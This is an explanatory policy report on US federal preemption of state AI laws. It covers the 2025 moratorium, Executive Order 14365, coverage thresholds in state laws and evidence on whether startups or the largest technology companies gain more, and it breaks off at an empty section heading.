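# Does federal preemption of state AI laws mainly help startups or the largest technology companies?

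## What preemption is, and what Washington has tried since 2025

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. States have enacted hundreds of AI laws, but most impose few obligations and typically do things like create study committees or set school curriculum guidelines, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), an update from a firm that follows state legislatures. A smaller number put significant duties on companies, and since 2025 the White House, Republican leaders in Congress and much of the AI industry have tried to stop states from passing or enforcing such laws.

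The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that differing state laws, which critics call a "patchwork", crush technology startups, which the firm calls "Little Tech". Opponents of preemption reply that removing those laws, especially without a federal standard to replace them, mainly protects the incumbents: Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the leading AI laboratories.

### Floors, ceilings and moratoria

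The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. Congress can expressly override state law in a statute, or courts can infer that Congress intended to from the statute's structure and purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) divides inferred preemption into two kinds. Field preemption applies when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both laws at once, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. An agency's regulation can also preempt state law, but generally only where Congress gave the agency power to write it.

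Congress can set a floor or a ceiling for state laws. A federal floor is a minimum standard, and stricter state laws stay in force. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organisation, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which overrides state pollution standards weaker than the federal one but lets states adopt stricter ones, as states have done. A federal ceiling is a standard that states may not exceed. A company that meets it has met the strictest rule on that subject anywhere in the country, which is why businesses that want uniformity ask for ceilings.

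A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set time, and Congress can pass one without writing any federal rules on AI. Omer Tene, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, told Bracy, who covered the 2025 proposal for the privacy association IAPP, that federal moratoria are rare and have usually concerned narrow technologies already under federal regulation, such as commercial drones.

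Much of the drafting fight is over savings clauses, which list the state laws that a preemptive law leaves in place. Duke University (2022) defines floor preemption as express preemption plus a savings clause for stricter state requirements, so one sentence in a bill can turn a ceiling into a floor. Other savings clauses protect a subject, such as child safety, or the ordinary right to sue. Even with a savings clause, a federal law can preempt state law that its preemption clause does not cover. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court found that federal car safety law impliedly preempted injury claims that the statute's preemption clause had not expressly displaced.

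### Three meanings of "mainly helps"

Whether preemption mainly helps startups or giants depends on whether savings are measured in dollars or as a share of revenue. In a hypothetical example, complying with differing state AI laws costs $100,000 for a startup with $2 million in yearly revenue and $20 million for a giant with $200 billion. If Congress preempts those laws, the giant saves 200 times as many dollars. But the startup saves 5 percent of its revenue and the giant only 0.01 percent, a 500-fold difference. The gap comes from fixed compliance costs, which do not grow with the company. A lawyer needs about as long to read fifty statutes for a company with ten employees as for one with ten thousand.

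Competitive position is a separate matter because it also depends on how repeal affects the rival. In the example, the startup becomes more competitive because repeal frees money it badly needs, while the savings matter little to the giant. But if the state law had a coverage threshold, so that it applied only above a certain level of size, spending or computing, and only the giant exceeded it, repeal would save the startup nothing and remove a cost that only the giant bore. Preemption would then help the giant on every measure, even if its sponsors presented it as help for startups.

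### The moratorium of 2025

The first and broadest attempt was a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, included in the 2025 Republican budget bill. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank opposed to the idea, the House Energy and Commerce Committee released its part of the bill on May 11 and passed it, with the moratorium included, three days later. Section 43201(c), as quoted in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026), would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. No federal rules would have replaced those laws.

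The proposed moratorium had exceptions, chiefly for laws whose primary purpose and effect was to clear the way for AI. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, left open whether general laws that merely touch AI would also have been preempted. It suggested that courts might read any ambiguity narrowly because of the traditional presumption against preemption. But states could not rely much on that presumption, because the Supreme Court held in 2016 that it no longer applies to express preemption clauses like the moratorium.

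The Senate could not adopt the House text unchanged. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass by simple majority, and the Byrd Rule bars provisions that are mostly non-budgetary from such bills. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a funding condition. States would have to observe a "temporary pause" to receive additional funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for high-speed internet in places without it. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

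Sources disagreed about how much money was at stake. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that states regulating AI would lose access only to a new $500 million fund. The Center for American Progress (2025) thought an earlier wording probably reached the whole $42.5 billion BEAD program. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025) reads the final drafts as putting BEAD funding at risk only for states that chose to take a share of the new $500 million, which explains the confusion. On that reading, a state could keep its AI laws by refusing the new money.

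That did not calm the opposition, which by Inside Privacy's count included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators thought their own states' AI laws were worth keeping and disliked the risk to popular internet grants. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the pause to five years, exempted certain state laws and tried to protect those on child online safety. She then abandoned it, saying the provision could let Big Tech continue to "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" and that Congress should pass online safety and privacy laws before blocking state AI laws. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment from Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell that struck the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

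Supporters tried again that autumn to pass preemption, this time through the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, though he was looking at other places, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Lawmakers left preemption out of the bill. McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026) treats that second failure as the reason the administration stopped waiting for Congress.

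### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. In it, he argued that fifty different regimes make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". He also said that some states push companies to build ideological bias into their models, and gave Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as an example. His third reason was that some state laws reach beyond state borders into interstate commerce.

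The order mentions startups only in that phrase. Trump told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include, at a minimum, laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that compel developers (companies that build or train models) or deployers (companies that use AI systems on customers, workers or the public) to disclose information in ways the Constitution forbids. Neither criterion depends on the size of the company being regulated. A leaked November draft named California's SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the most powerful models, and blamed such laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture is when an industry, or some firms in it, shape rules for their own benefit. The signed version dropped both passages, but Bullock still thought SB 53 was a probable target.

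An executive order cannot override a state law, because it only instructs federal officials, and preemption needs an act of Congress or an agency rule that Congress authorised. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Tries to Thwart “Onerous” AI State Regulation* says more cautiously that preemption by decree without a clear delegation from Congress is not a generally accepted practice. Trump did not claim otherwise in the order. He told agencies to sue, withhold money and look for preemptive power in existing statutes. In Nextgov/FCW's *Trump plans to sign order preempting state AI laws*, Adam Thierer of R Street defended this approach as the natural response to a Congress too dysfunctional to write a national framework.

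**Lawsuits.** The Attorney General had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws, and did so on January 9, 2026, according to Baker Botts (2026). Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, expected the task force to rely mainly on the dormant commerce clause, the doctrine that states may not unduly burden trade between states even where Congress has stayed silent. Andreessen Horowitz had made that argument in September 2025. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes it harder to win, because the Supreme Court held there that a state law generally survives unless it purposely discriminates against out-of-state business. A law that burdened outside developers and exempted local ones would be easier to strike down. Advocates of the argument prefer *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down a neutral law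 whose burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. To win under *Pike*, though, the task force would have to persuade a judge that a safety law does little to improve safety, and Bullock regards that as a policy judgment that courts leave to legislatures.

The task force took up its first case in April, when it joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's AI law. The state rewrote the law in May. In a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom warned that the department would have a harder time in cases it brings alone, and that lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time.

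Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds from the BEAD broadband program. Bullock put these funds, which are left for uses other than building networks, at more than $21 billion. Trump also told every agency to consider similar conditions on its discretionary grants. Congress set a formula for BEAD and never mentioned AI, so states could argue that Commerce has no authority to add such a condition. They could cite a November 2025 ruling in which a federal court in Rhode Island threw out immigration conditions that the Transportation Department had attached to its grants. But the BEAD statute exempts the program's decisions from the usual administrative law, and in suits brought under the statute, courts must uphold those decisions unless there was corruption, fraud or misconduct. Bullock says nobody knows who would win.

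He still thinks this provision is the most likely to change what states do, because the prospect of waiting years for the money may be enough to sway them. It would put more pressure on small conservative states with large rural populations, which need the broadband funds, than on California and New York, which can afford to go without them and keep their laws.

**Agency preemption.** Once Commerce publishes its list, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has 90 days to start considering a national disclosure standard that would override state ones. But the FCC's statute covers telecommunications services, which do not include AI. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a firm supporter of preemption, called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, was told to explain when the federal ban on deception preempts state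 laws that make models alter truthful outputs. Bullock could find no case of the FTC using its deception power to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. He also doubts the premise, since Colorado's original law forbade only discrimination that was already unlawful and did not require any output to be false.

Very little of this happened on time. The Commerce list, the broadband notice and the FTC statement were all due on March 11, 2026, and Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found none of them public six weeks later. Commerce had still not published its list on June 22, so the FCC had nothing to act on. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of Commerce that runs BEAD, said on March 6 that it needed more time to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment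 Funding* (2026). Neenan (2026), in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, reported that in September NTIA directed some of the $21 billion to homes and businesses still without service and said that further guidance on non-deployment money would not come soon.

The threat to broadband money still had an effect in at least one state. MultiState reports that Virginia's lawmakers held back on AI legislation in their 2026 session partly because of it, although the Commerce Department had not named any state law as onerous. This fits the Center for American Progress's prediction that the order would serve mainly as intimidation. The effect was much weaker nationwide. Lawmakers in both parties kept introducing AI bills, and the overall trend was still upward.

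### Back to Congress in 2026

The order also called for a legislative recommendation, and the White House published a four-page one on March 20, 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026), the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws on AI developers' liability, to shield developers from lawsuits and to avoid creating a new federal rulemaking agency. Trump's order had promised a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the recommendation put more emphasis on minimizing burdens than on setting a standard.

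In June, an offer emerged to trade preemption for online safety laws, close to the condition Blackburn had set a year earlier. The same month, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward a House draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group immediately complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

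On July 1 the FTC finally produced a draft of its statement, voting 2–0 to seek comment on the view that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Even a final statement could not by itself displace a state law, but companies could cite it in court.

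Obernolte and Trahan have put forward the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which is narrower than the executive actions. The bargaining changed in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress, which they will control from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). On November 19, Trahan published an outline of the bill that calls for floor preemption, which would leave state laws in force if they are more protective than the federal one. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast reviewed the year's federal attempts to override state AI laws and listed an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, but no statute.

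## The case that state AI laws hurt startups most

Andreessen Horowitz introduced the name Little Tech in July 2024. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) wrote in *The Little Tech Agenda* that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to startups, and that large companies use regulatory capture to "pull the rope ladder up behind them". They did not discuss state AI laws. Seven months later, Perault (2025), the firm's head of AI policy, argued in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* that differing state laws may burden large platforms but "have the power to cripple Little Tech".

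The argument holds only if four premises are true: many differing state laws exist or are coming, complying with them is largely a fixed cost, the laws apply to startups, and preemption would remove that cost. The third premise is the hardest to reconcile with the texts of the laws.

### Premise 1: many differing state laws exist or are coming

Advocates of preemption usually start with the number of state AI bills. In *Who Regulates AI?*, a conversation published by the venture firm a16z, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier put the 2025 total at about 1,100 and called it "just insane". MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* (2025) gives a final count of 1,208 bills, of which states enacted 144.

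Few of those laws require anything of a private AI company. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) found that 110 of the 136 laws enacted by November 21 put no duties on private developers or deployers. Of these, 65 dealt with deepfakes, 19 with government's own use of AI, and 26 contained no mandate, though a few of the deepfake laws do give websites duties, such as removing sexual deepfakes on request. That left 26 laws with private-sector duties, and 15 of them applied only to deployers in a narrow field such as health care or food delivery. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted 210 bills and 20 laws, including only measures likely to affect private AI companies.

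Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the 2025 moratorium, instead counted existing laws that the moratorium would have blocked, whatever year they passed. Its total was at least 200, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). The examples in Public Citizen's *List of State AI and Tech Protections Impacted by Cruz Moratorium* include a Tennessee law against AI impersonation of musicians and a North Dakota law that requires a human to review certain health insurance decisions. Neither law would require most software startups to do anything. Supporters and opponents of preemption both have a reason to count broadly, since a high number makes both the burden of state laws and the loss from blocking them look greater.

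By March 2026, legislators in 45 states had proposed more than 1,500 AI bills, already above the total for 2025 (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026, *The Evidence Gap*). But by July 1, 29 states had enacted 109 new AI laws, down from 121 laws in 39 states at the same point a year earlier (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*).

State laws on the most powerful models largely have the same requirements, so having many of them does not create a patchwork. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in which states ask developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Frazier, who supports a national approach, granted that the "vast majority" of the 2025 bills were narrow and dealt with matters that belong to the states.

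Chatbot laws are a better example of the problem. States enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026. According to Brennen, most build on earlier laws in California and New York, but they differ on age verification and parental supervision. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) notes that Oregon also lets individuals sue and that Georgia covers chatbots embedded in other products. A startup that offers one chatbot nationwide has to account for these differences.

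### Premise 2: compliance is largely a fixed cost

Perault argues that state AI laws hurt startups more because they have smaller staffs. A large platform may have hundreds or thousands of lawyers and can assign a few to state law, while some startups have no full-time lawyer. When a law requires a change to a product, a startup has to take engineers away from building the product.

Startups also have fewer ways to avoid the cost, according to *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025). In the 2023 pork case, the Supreme Court noted that farmers could leave the California market, set aside part of their operations for it, or pass costs on to customers. These options are much less practical for AI developers. A developer that releases an open-source model cannot keep it out of one state, and a risk assessment has to cover the whole model. Many AI tools are free, so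 their developers cannot recover costs by raising prices. Large companies face this last problem too, but they can cover the costs with other revenue.

In a hypothetical example, five states each pass an AI law that costs every covered company $100,000 a year. The combined $500,000 is 10 percent of annual revenue for a startup that takes in $5 million and 0.001 percent for a company that takes in $50 billion. The startup would pay nothing if coverage thresholds exempted it from all five laws.

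The added burden also depends on how much the laws overlap. If the first of five state laws costs a startup $100,000, and the other four mostly repeat it and add only $20,000 each, the startup pays $180,000. A single federal law with the same content would still cost it $100,000, so only $80,000 of the burden comes from having five laws instead of one.

Evidence on actual compliance costs is limited. Wu and Liu (2023), in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, simulated a company with $2 million in revenue whose fixed compliance cost rises from $200,000 to $600,000. Its operating margin falls from 13 percent to minus 7 percent, while the margin of a "tech giant" falls from 22 percent to 20 percent. But the inputs are invented, and the "tech giant" has only $20 million in revenue.

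Wu and Liu also report actual figures from PerceptIn, the self-driving vehicle startup they run. They budgeted 20 working days to deal with regulators for one European city and needed 400. Compliance averaged $344,000 per deployment, against about $150,000 for research and development. These figures illustrate the danger to a small company, but self-driving vehicles face far closer scrutiny than most software, and the cases come from China, Europe and Japan.

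Privacy law in the United States offers a closer comparison. In an impact assessment for California's attorney general, Berkeley Economic Advising and Research (2019) estimated that starting to comply with the California Consumer Privacy Act would cost $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees and an average of $2 million for firms with more than 500. The larger firms would pay 40 times as much, but many of them have far more than 40 times as many employees. These were forecasts made before any company had complied with the final rules.

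After the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, small companies' profits fell by 12 percent and large companies' by less than 5 percent, according to a study cited by Perault and Ramaswamy. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that the entry of new ones fell by half.

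Market concentration also rose temporarily. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15 percent for European users. Smaller suppliers lost the most business, which made the market 17 percent more concentrated, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect faded by the end of 2018.

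This is good evidence that regulation can hurt small firms more than large ones, but weaker evidence for preemption. GDPR applies to companies of almost any size, whereas several of the best-known state AI laws exempt small ones. GDPR is also a single law for the whole European Union, so most of the damage came from its requirements, not from differences between countries. A demanding federal AI law could hurt startups in the same way.

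Even supporters of preemption acknowledge that data on the cost of state AI laws is missing. ACT | The App Association (2025), a trade group for app makers, writes that the full financial impact "remains unclear". Ramaswamy and Perault complain that courts rarely see systematic data on either the costs or the benefits of state laws. The costs are probably largely fixed, as the argument assumes, but nobody knows how large they are.

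### Premise 3: the laws bind startups

Some of the most prominent state AI laws apply mainly to giants, while others have no size threshold at all.

| Law | Whom it binds | Effect of company size |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | Frontier developers | Strictest duties start above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| New York RAISE Act (2026 version) | Frontier developers | Follows California's language |
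| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Frontier developers | Audit duty covers only large developers |
| California AB 2013 (2024) | Developers of public generative AI systems | No size exemption |
| California SB 243 (2025) | Operators of companion chatbots | No size exemption |
| Illinois HB 3773 (2024) | Employers that use AI in decisions about workers | Covers employers with as few as one employee |
| Colorado SB 205 (2024, never in force) | Developers and deployers of AI for decisions such as hiring and lending | Partial exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees |

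California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and send summaries of certain risk assessments to the state. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the thresholds as a deliberate attempt to spare smaller companies. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must still publish a transparency report about each model. A startup could fall into that group, but only if it could afford to train a model using more than 10^26 operations.

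Perault and Ramaswamy warned in 2025 that New York's RAISE Act would be onerous for companies without a general counsel. The bill then had a floor of $100 million in computing costs, which few such companies could reach. Their objection to the bill's coverage of distilled models, which are trained on another model's outputs, was stronger. New York removed the floor and the distillation language in March 2026 and adopted California's wording, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Illinois went further than either state by requiring outside audits from 2028, but again only for large frontier developers.

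Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, argues that laws on frontier models still affect companies that build products on top of those models. This is plausible because developers could pass on the cost of complying through higher prices. But publishing a safety framework costs little compared with training a frontier model, so the effect on prices is probably small.

The argument is much stronger for California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) lists exemptions for security, aircraft operation and national defense, but none for small companies. A company that fine-tunes another firm's model also counts as a developer, according to Foley & Lardner's *I Build Generative AI Technology* (2024). The law could therefore apply to a tiny startup that adapts a model into a shopping assistant,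 one of the example products in Alston & Bird's *California Passes Generative AI Training Transparency Bill*. The startup's duty would be fairly light, because the summary only has to be high-level. Engine is more worried about AB 412, a California proposal that would make developers keep databases of all the copyrighted material in their training data, which it says startups could not afford.

Chatbot laws can be more demanding. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors every three hours to take a break. It exempts customer service bots and some other products, so it covers small companion-chatbot companies but not many business startups. Engine's harshest example is Tennessee's SB 1493. Engine says it makes it a felony to knowingly train AI for certain kinds of emotional support or simulated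 human conversation, and lets people sue for $150,000 in damages.

State laws on AI in hiring apply to small companies that use AI but don't develop it. Illinois's HB 3773 requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and it forbids uses that result in discrimination. A startup with a few employees could have duties under that law because it bought a tool to screen job applications.

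### Colorado as the hard case

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 205, came closest to the kind of law Andreessen Horowitz describes. It covered "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or another important opportunity. Developers had to give deployers documentation about their systems and use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers had to run risk management programs and carry out impact assessments.

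The exemption for small firms was narrow. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk program and the impact assessments, but only if it used the system as the developer intended and did not train it on its own data. It still owed its customers reasonable care and certain notices. Small developers had no exemption, so a five-person startup selling hiring software would have had the same basic duties as Microsoft.

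Governor Jared Polis, who signed the act, later supported the federal moratorium, according to MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025). The legislature delayed the act until June 30, 2026. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's suit, which relied partly on the dormant commerce clause, and a court paused enforcement. On May 14 Polis signed SB 189, which replaced the act before it took effect. The new law drops the risk programs, impact assessments and duty of care, and requires notice and disclosure instead. It takes effect in January 2027, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

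Both sides can use this history. States do pass laws that would burden startups heavily, and a lawsuit by a leading AI laboratory, with federal support, helped remove Colorado's. But Colorado's legislature made the change without any preemptive law from Congress. Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025) recounts that Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025 because of its burden on "smaller firms and startups". The danger has since shrunk, but it remains. New York's Senate passed a Colorado-style bill with mandatory independent audits in 2026 and sent it to the Assembly in June. Because Colorado's original act never took effect, it produced no data on what compliance would have cost.

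### Premise 4: preemption would remove the cost

How much a startup saves depends on which laws Congress preempts. If Congress overrode only the frontier laws, most startups would save nothing, because those laws don't apply to them. The laws that apply to startups are harder to remove. Trump's December 2025 order listed child safety among the subjects that federal preemption should leave to states, and many chatbot laws are at least partly about protecting children. A chatbot startup could therefore still face most of its compliance costs even if Congress preempted other state AI laws.

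Perault, of Andreessen Horowitz, also wants states to keep enforcing consumer protection, civil rights and criminal law, including against companies that use AI. A startup whose hiring tool discriminates would therefore still need a lawyer under preemption. Preemption also creates legal work, since MultiState expects most state laws to be borderline cases that courts would have to decide. Until they did, a cautious startup might comply with those laws anyway.

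Startup groups mostly ask for uniform rules. Engine says the central problem is "the lack of consistency" across states, and wants Congress to set consistent consumer protections and company obligations. ACT also wants a national framework that overrides inconsistent state laws. It says it speaks for small businesses that build on AI models, but it told Bloomberg News in 2022 that more than half of its money came from Apple.

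Trade groups for the largest companies make nearly the same case. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, warns of rising compliance costs and calls for a "consistent national approach" in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026). Large companies and startups may both gain from uniform rules, so their agreement does not show which would gain more.

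### The case for a "learning period"

Market-oriented think tanks also argue for stopping state laws because states are regulating before anyone understands the technology's harms or the effects of the rules. This argument depends less on what the laws cost today. The Free State Foundation complains in *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) that lawmakers have had little chance to identify market failures or study costs and benefits. On this view, Congress should impose a moratorium, let researchers gather evidence, and then decide what states may do.

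Perault endorsed the idea in 2025 to prevent early state laws from doing lasting damage to competition. If established companies adapt to those laws and new companies never start, repealing the laws later may not undo the loss. Thierer testified to the House Judiciary Committee that "paperwork favors the powerful" because companies with resources get through regulatory demands and others do not. ACT adds that a pause would give officials time to consult small businesses.

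A moratorium on state AI laws would limit what researchers can learn about their effects. Ramaswamy and Perault want states to run pilot programs, compare different rules and publish reviews every six to twelve months after a law takes effect. That is possible only if some states are free to regulate. The ten-year ban in the House's 2025 bill would have blocked most such experiments for far longer than economists needed to detect the first effects of GDPR.

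Not all market-oriented think tanks agree that states should wait. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Laws like SB 53 would provide some of the evidence a learning period would need, because they require frontier developers to publish information about their models and safety practices.

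## The case that preemption mainly protects the largest companies

Critics of preemption argue that the biggest companies would gain most from it, because the strictest state laws and the largest liabilities fall on them, they have asked for preemption, and Congress has put nothing in place of the laws it would remove. Congress has not enacted a replacement, but many of the laws at risk also bind small companies, and a company that lobbies against a law would not necessarily gain more than its rivals from repeal.

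### Which companies the threatened laws bind

The 2025 moratorium shows what broad preemption could remove. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, Haykel (2025) reviewed 16 state laws for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that warned against the moratorium. Haykel thought the moratorium would likely void six and possibly another eight. The other two, which cover how state agencies use AI, seemed safe. Most of the laws at risk are listed below.

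| Subject | State laws | Would the moratorium have voided them? | Whom they mainly constrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's online safety | New York SB 7694A, Connecticut SB 3, Utah SB 194 | Possibly | Social media platforms |
| Deepfakes and impersonation | Wisconsin AB 664, Virginia HB 2124, Tennessee SB 2096 | Possibly | Political advertisers and anyone who fakes a person's voice or image |
| AI in hiring | Illinois HB 3773 and HB 2557 | Likely | Employers |
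| Telling consumers about AI | Utah SB 149 | Likely | Businesses whose customers deal with generative AI |
| Labels on AI content | California SB 942 | Likely | Generative AI providers with over a million monthly users |
| Training data | California AB 2013 | Likely | Developers of any size |
| Algorithmic discrimination | Colorado SB 205 | Likely | Developers and deployers |

The moratorium put the children's safety laws at risk because it covered "automated decision systems", defined to include any process based on machine learning or data analytics that issues a recommendation to replace or materially influence a human decision. A social media feed recommends posts, so a court could have applied the moratorium to laws on addictive feeds. Haykel doubted that Congress was aiming at such laws but thought the plain wording could cover them. Much of the benefit would have gone to Meta, which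 owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube.

The deepfake laws mostly restrain people who misuse AI, whatever the size of the company that built it. The House exempted criminal penalties from its moratorium, so Virginia could still have prosecuted someone who used a deepfake for fraud. But the victim might have lost the right to sue under the same law. In *Stop AI Preemption*, a brief for Public Citizen, Branch wrote that the exemption was no real win because people hold companies accountable mainly through civil law.

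The critics' first claim is therefore right about laws on social media and frontier models, but not about laws on hiring tools and training data, which also bind startups.

The critics' case is stronger on liability. A company with hundreds of millions of users can face lawsuits and investigations in every state. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reports that a coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI on June 12, 2026, while the White House and Congress were negotiating over preemption. In March, the White House had proposed that states should not penalize developers for other people's unlawful use of their models, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. Google had asked for much the same a year earlier, in a filing that said developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", as quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI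 action plan*.

A liability shield for model developers would also protect small developers, which might need it more than large ones because one large judgment could bankrupt them. But many AI startups build products on another company's model. If such a product causes harm and the victim cannot sue the model's developer, the startup is the obvious company left to sue, so the shield could leave those startups worse off.

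### What the largest companies asked for

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed that companies voluntarily give the federal government information about their models in return for relief from state laws. Lehane complained about 781 state bills, but the specific request covered only state rules on the security of frontier models, such as California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024. Lehane wrote that this would help "AI companies of all sizes", although SB 1047 was aimed mainly at the largest developers. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had been loudly calling for AI legislation a year or two earlier.

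OpenAI has since returned to asking for binding rules. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, proposes a federal law based on the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Large frontier developers would need yearly outside audits. Once the government had enough expertise, it would evaluate the most capable models before release, though it could not block them. Congress would then preempt state laws on the same risks, while states could still regulate subjects such as youth protection.

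Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, describes "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws and Congress turns them into a national standard. Lehane again cites small companies, warning that differing state laws would divert developers' resources, "especially at start-ups".

Google's position has also softened. In March 2025 it asked the government to preempt "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development". In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), Google says it has supported state laws that require frontier safety frameworks, but wants the federal government to take the lead on national security. It proposes an industry-funded regulator under federal oversight, with independent directors and industry representatives on its board. Critics of regulatory capture would object to the industry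 representatives.

In 2025, Meta asked for preemption of state laws that conflict with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda", according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Most of Meta's filing, however, was about the freedom to release models that anyone can download.

Microsoft did not mention preemption in its 2025 filing. But Obsolete cites a Financial Times report that a lobbyist for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta was pushing for the moratorium that June. In January 2026 the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, said that federal law should preempt state laws on issues where Congress sets a national approach, according to MLex's *Business Software Alliance calls for US AI law 'preemption with precision'* (2026). In July, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticized the federal government's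 handling of new models, not state laws, as "regulation without transparent or complete rules" (Nolan, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, 2026).

The largest companies did ask for preemption, but their filings did not ask for a ten-year ban on nearly all state AI regulation without federal rules to replace it. TechNet, a trade group that includes OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, came closest by suggesting a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until Congress adopted national standards. A tech lobbyist told Obsolete that the broader moratorium was a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz. According to the lobbyist, the largest companies wanted the same thing but thought that asking for it would look greedy. This is weak evidence because the lobbyist is anonymous, but it gives some reason to doubt that the moratorium was Big Tech's plan.

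### What lobbying can and cannot show

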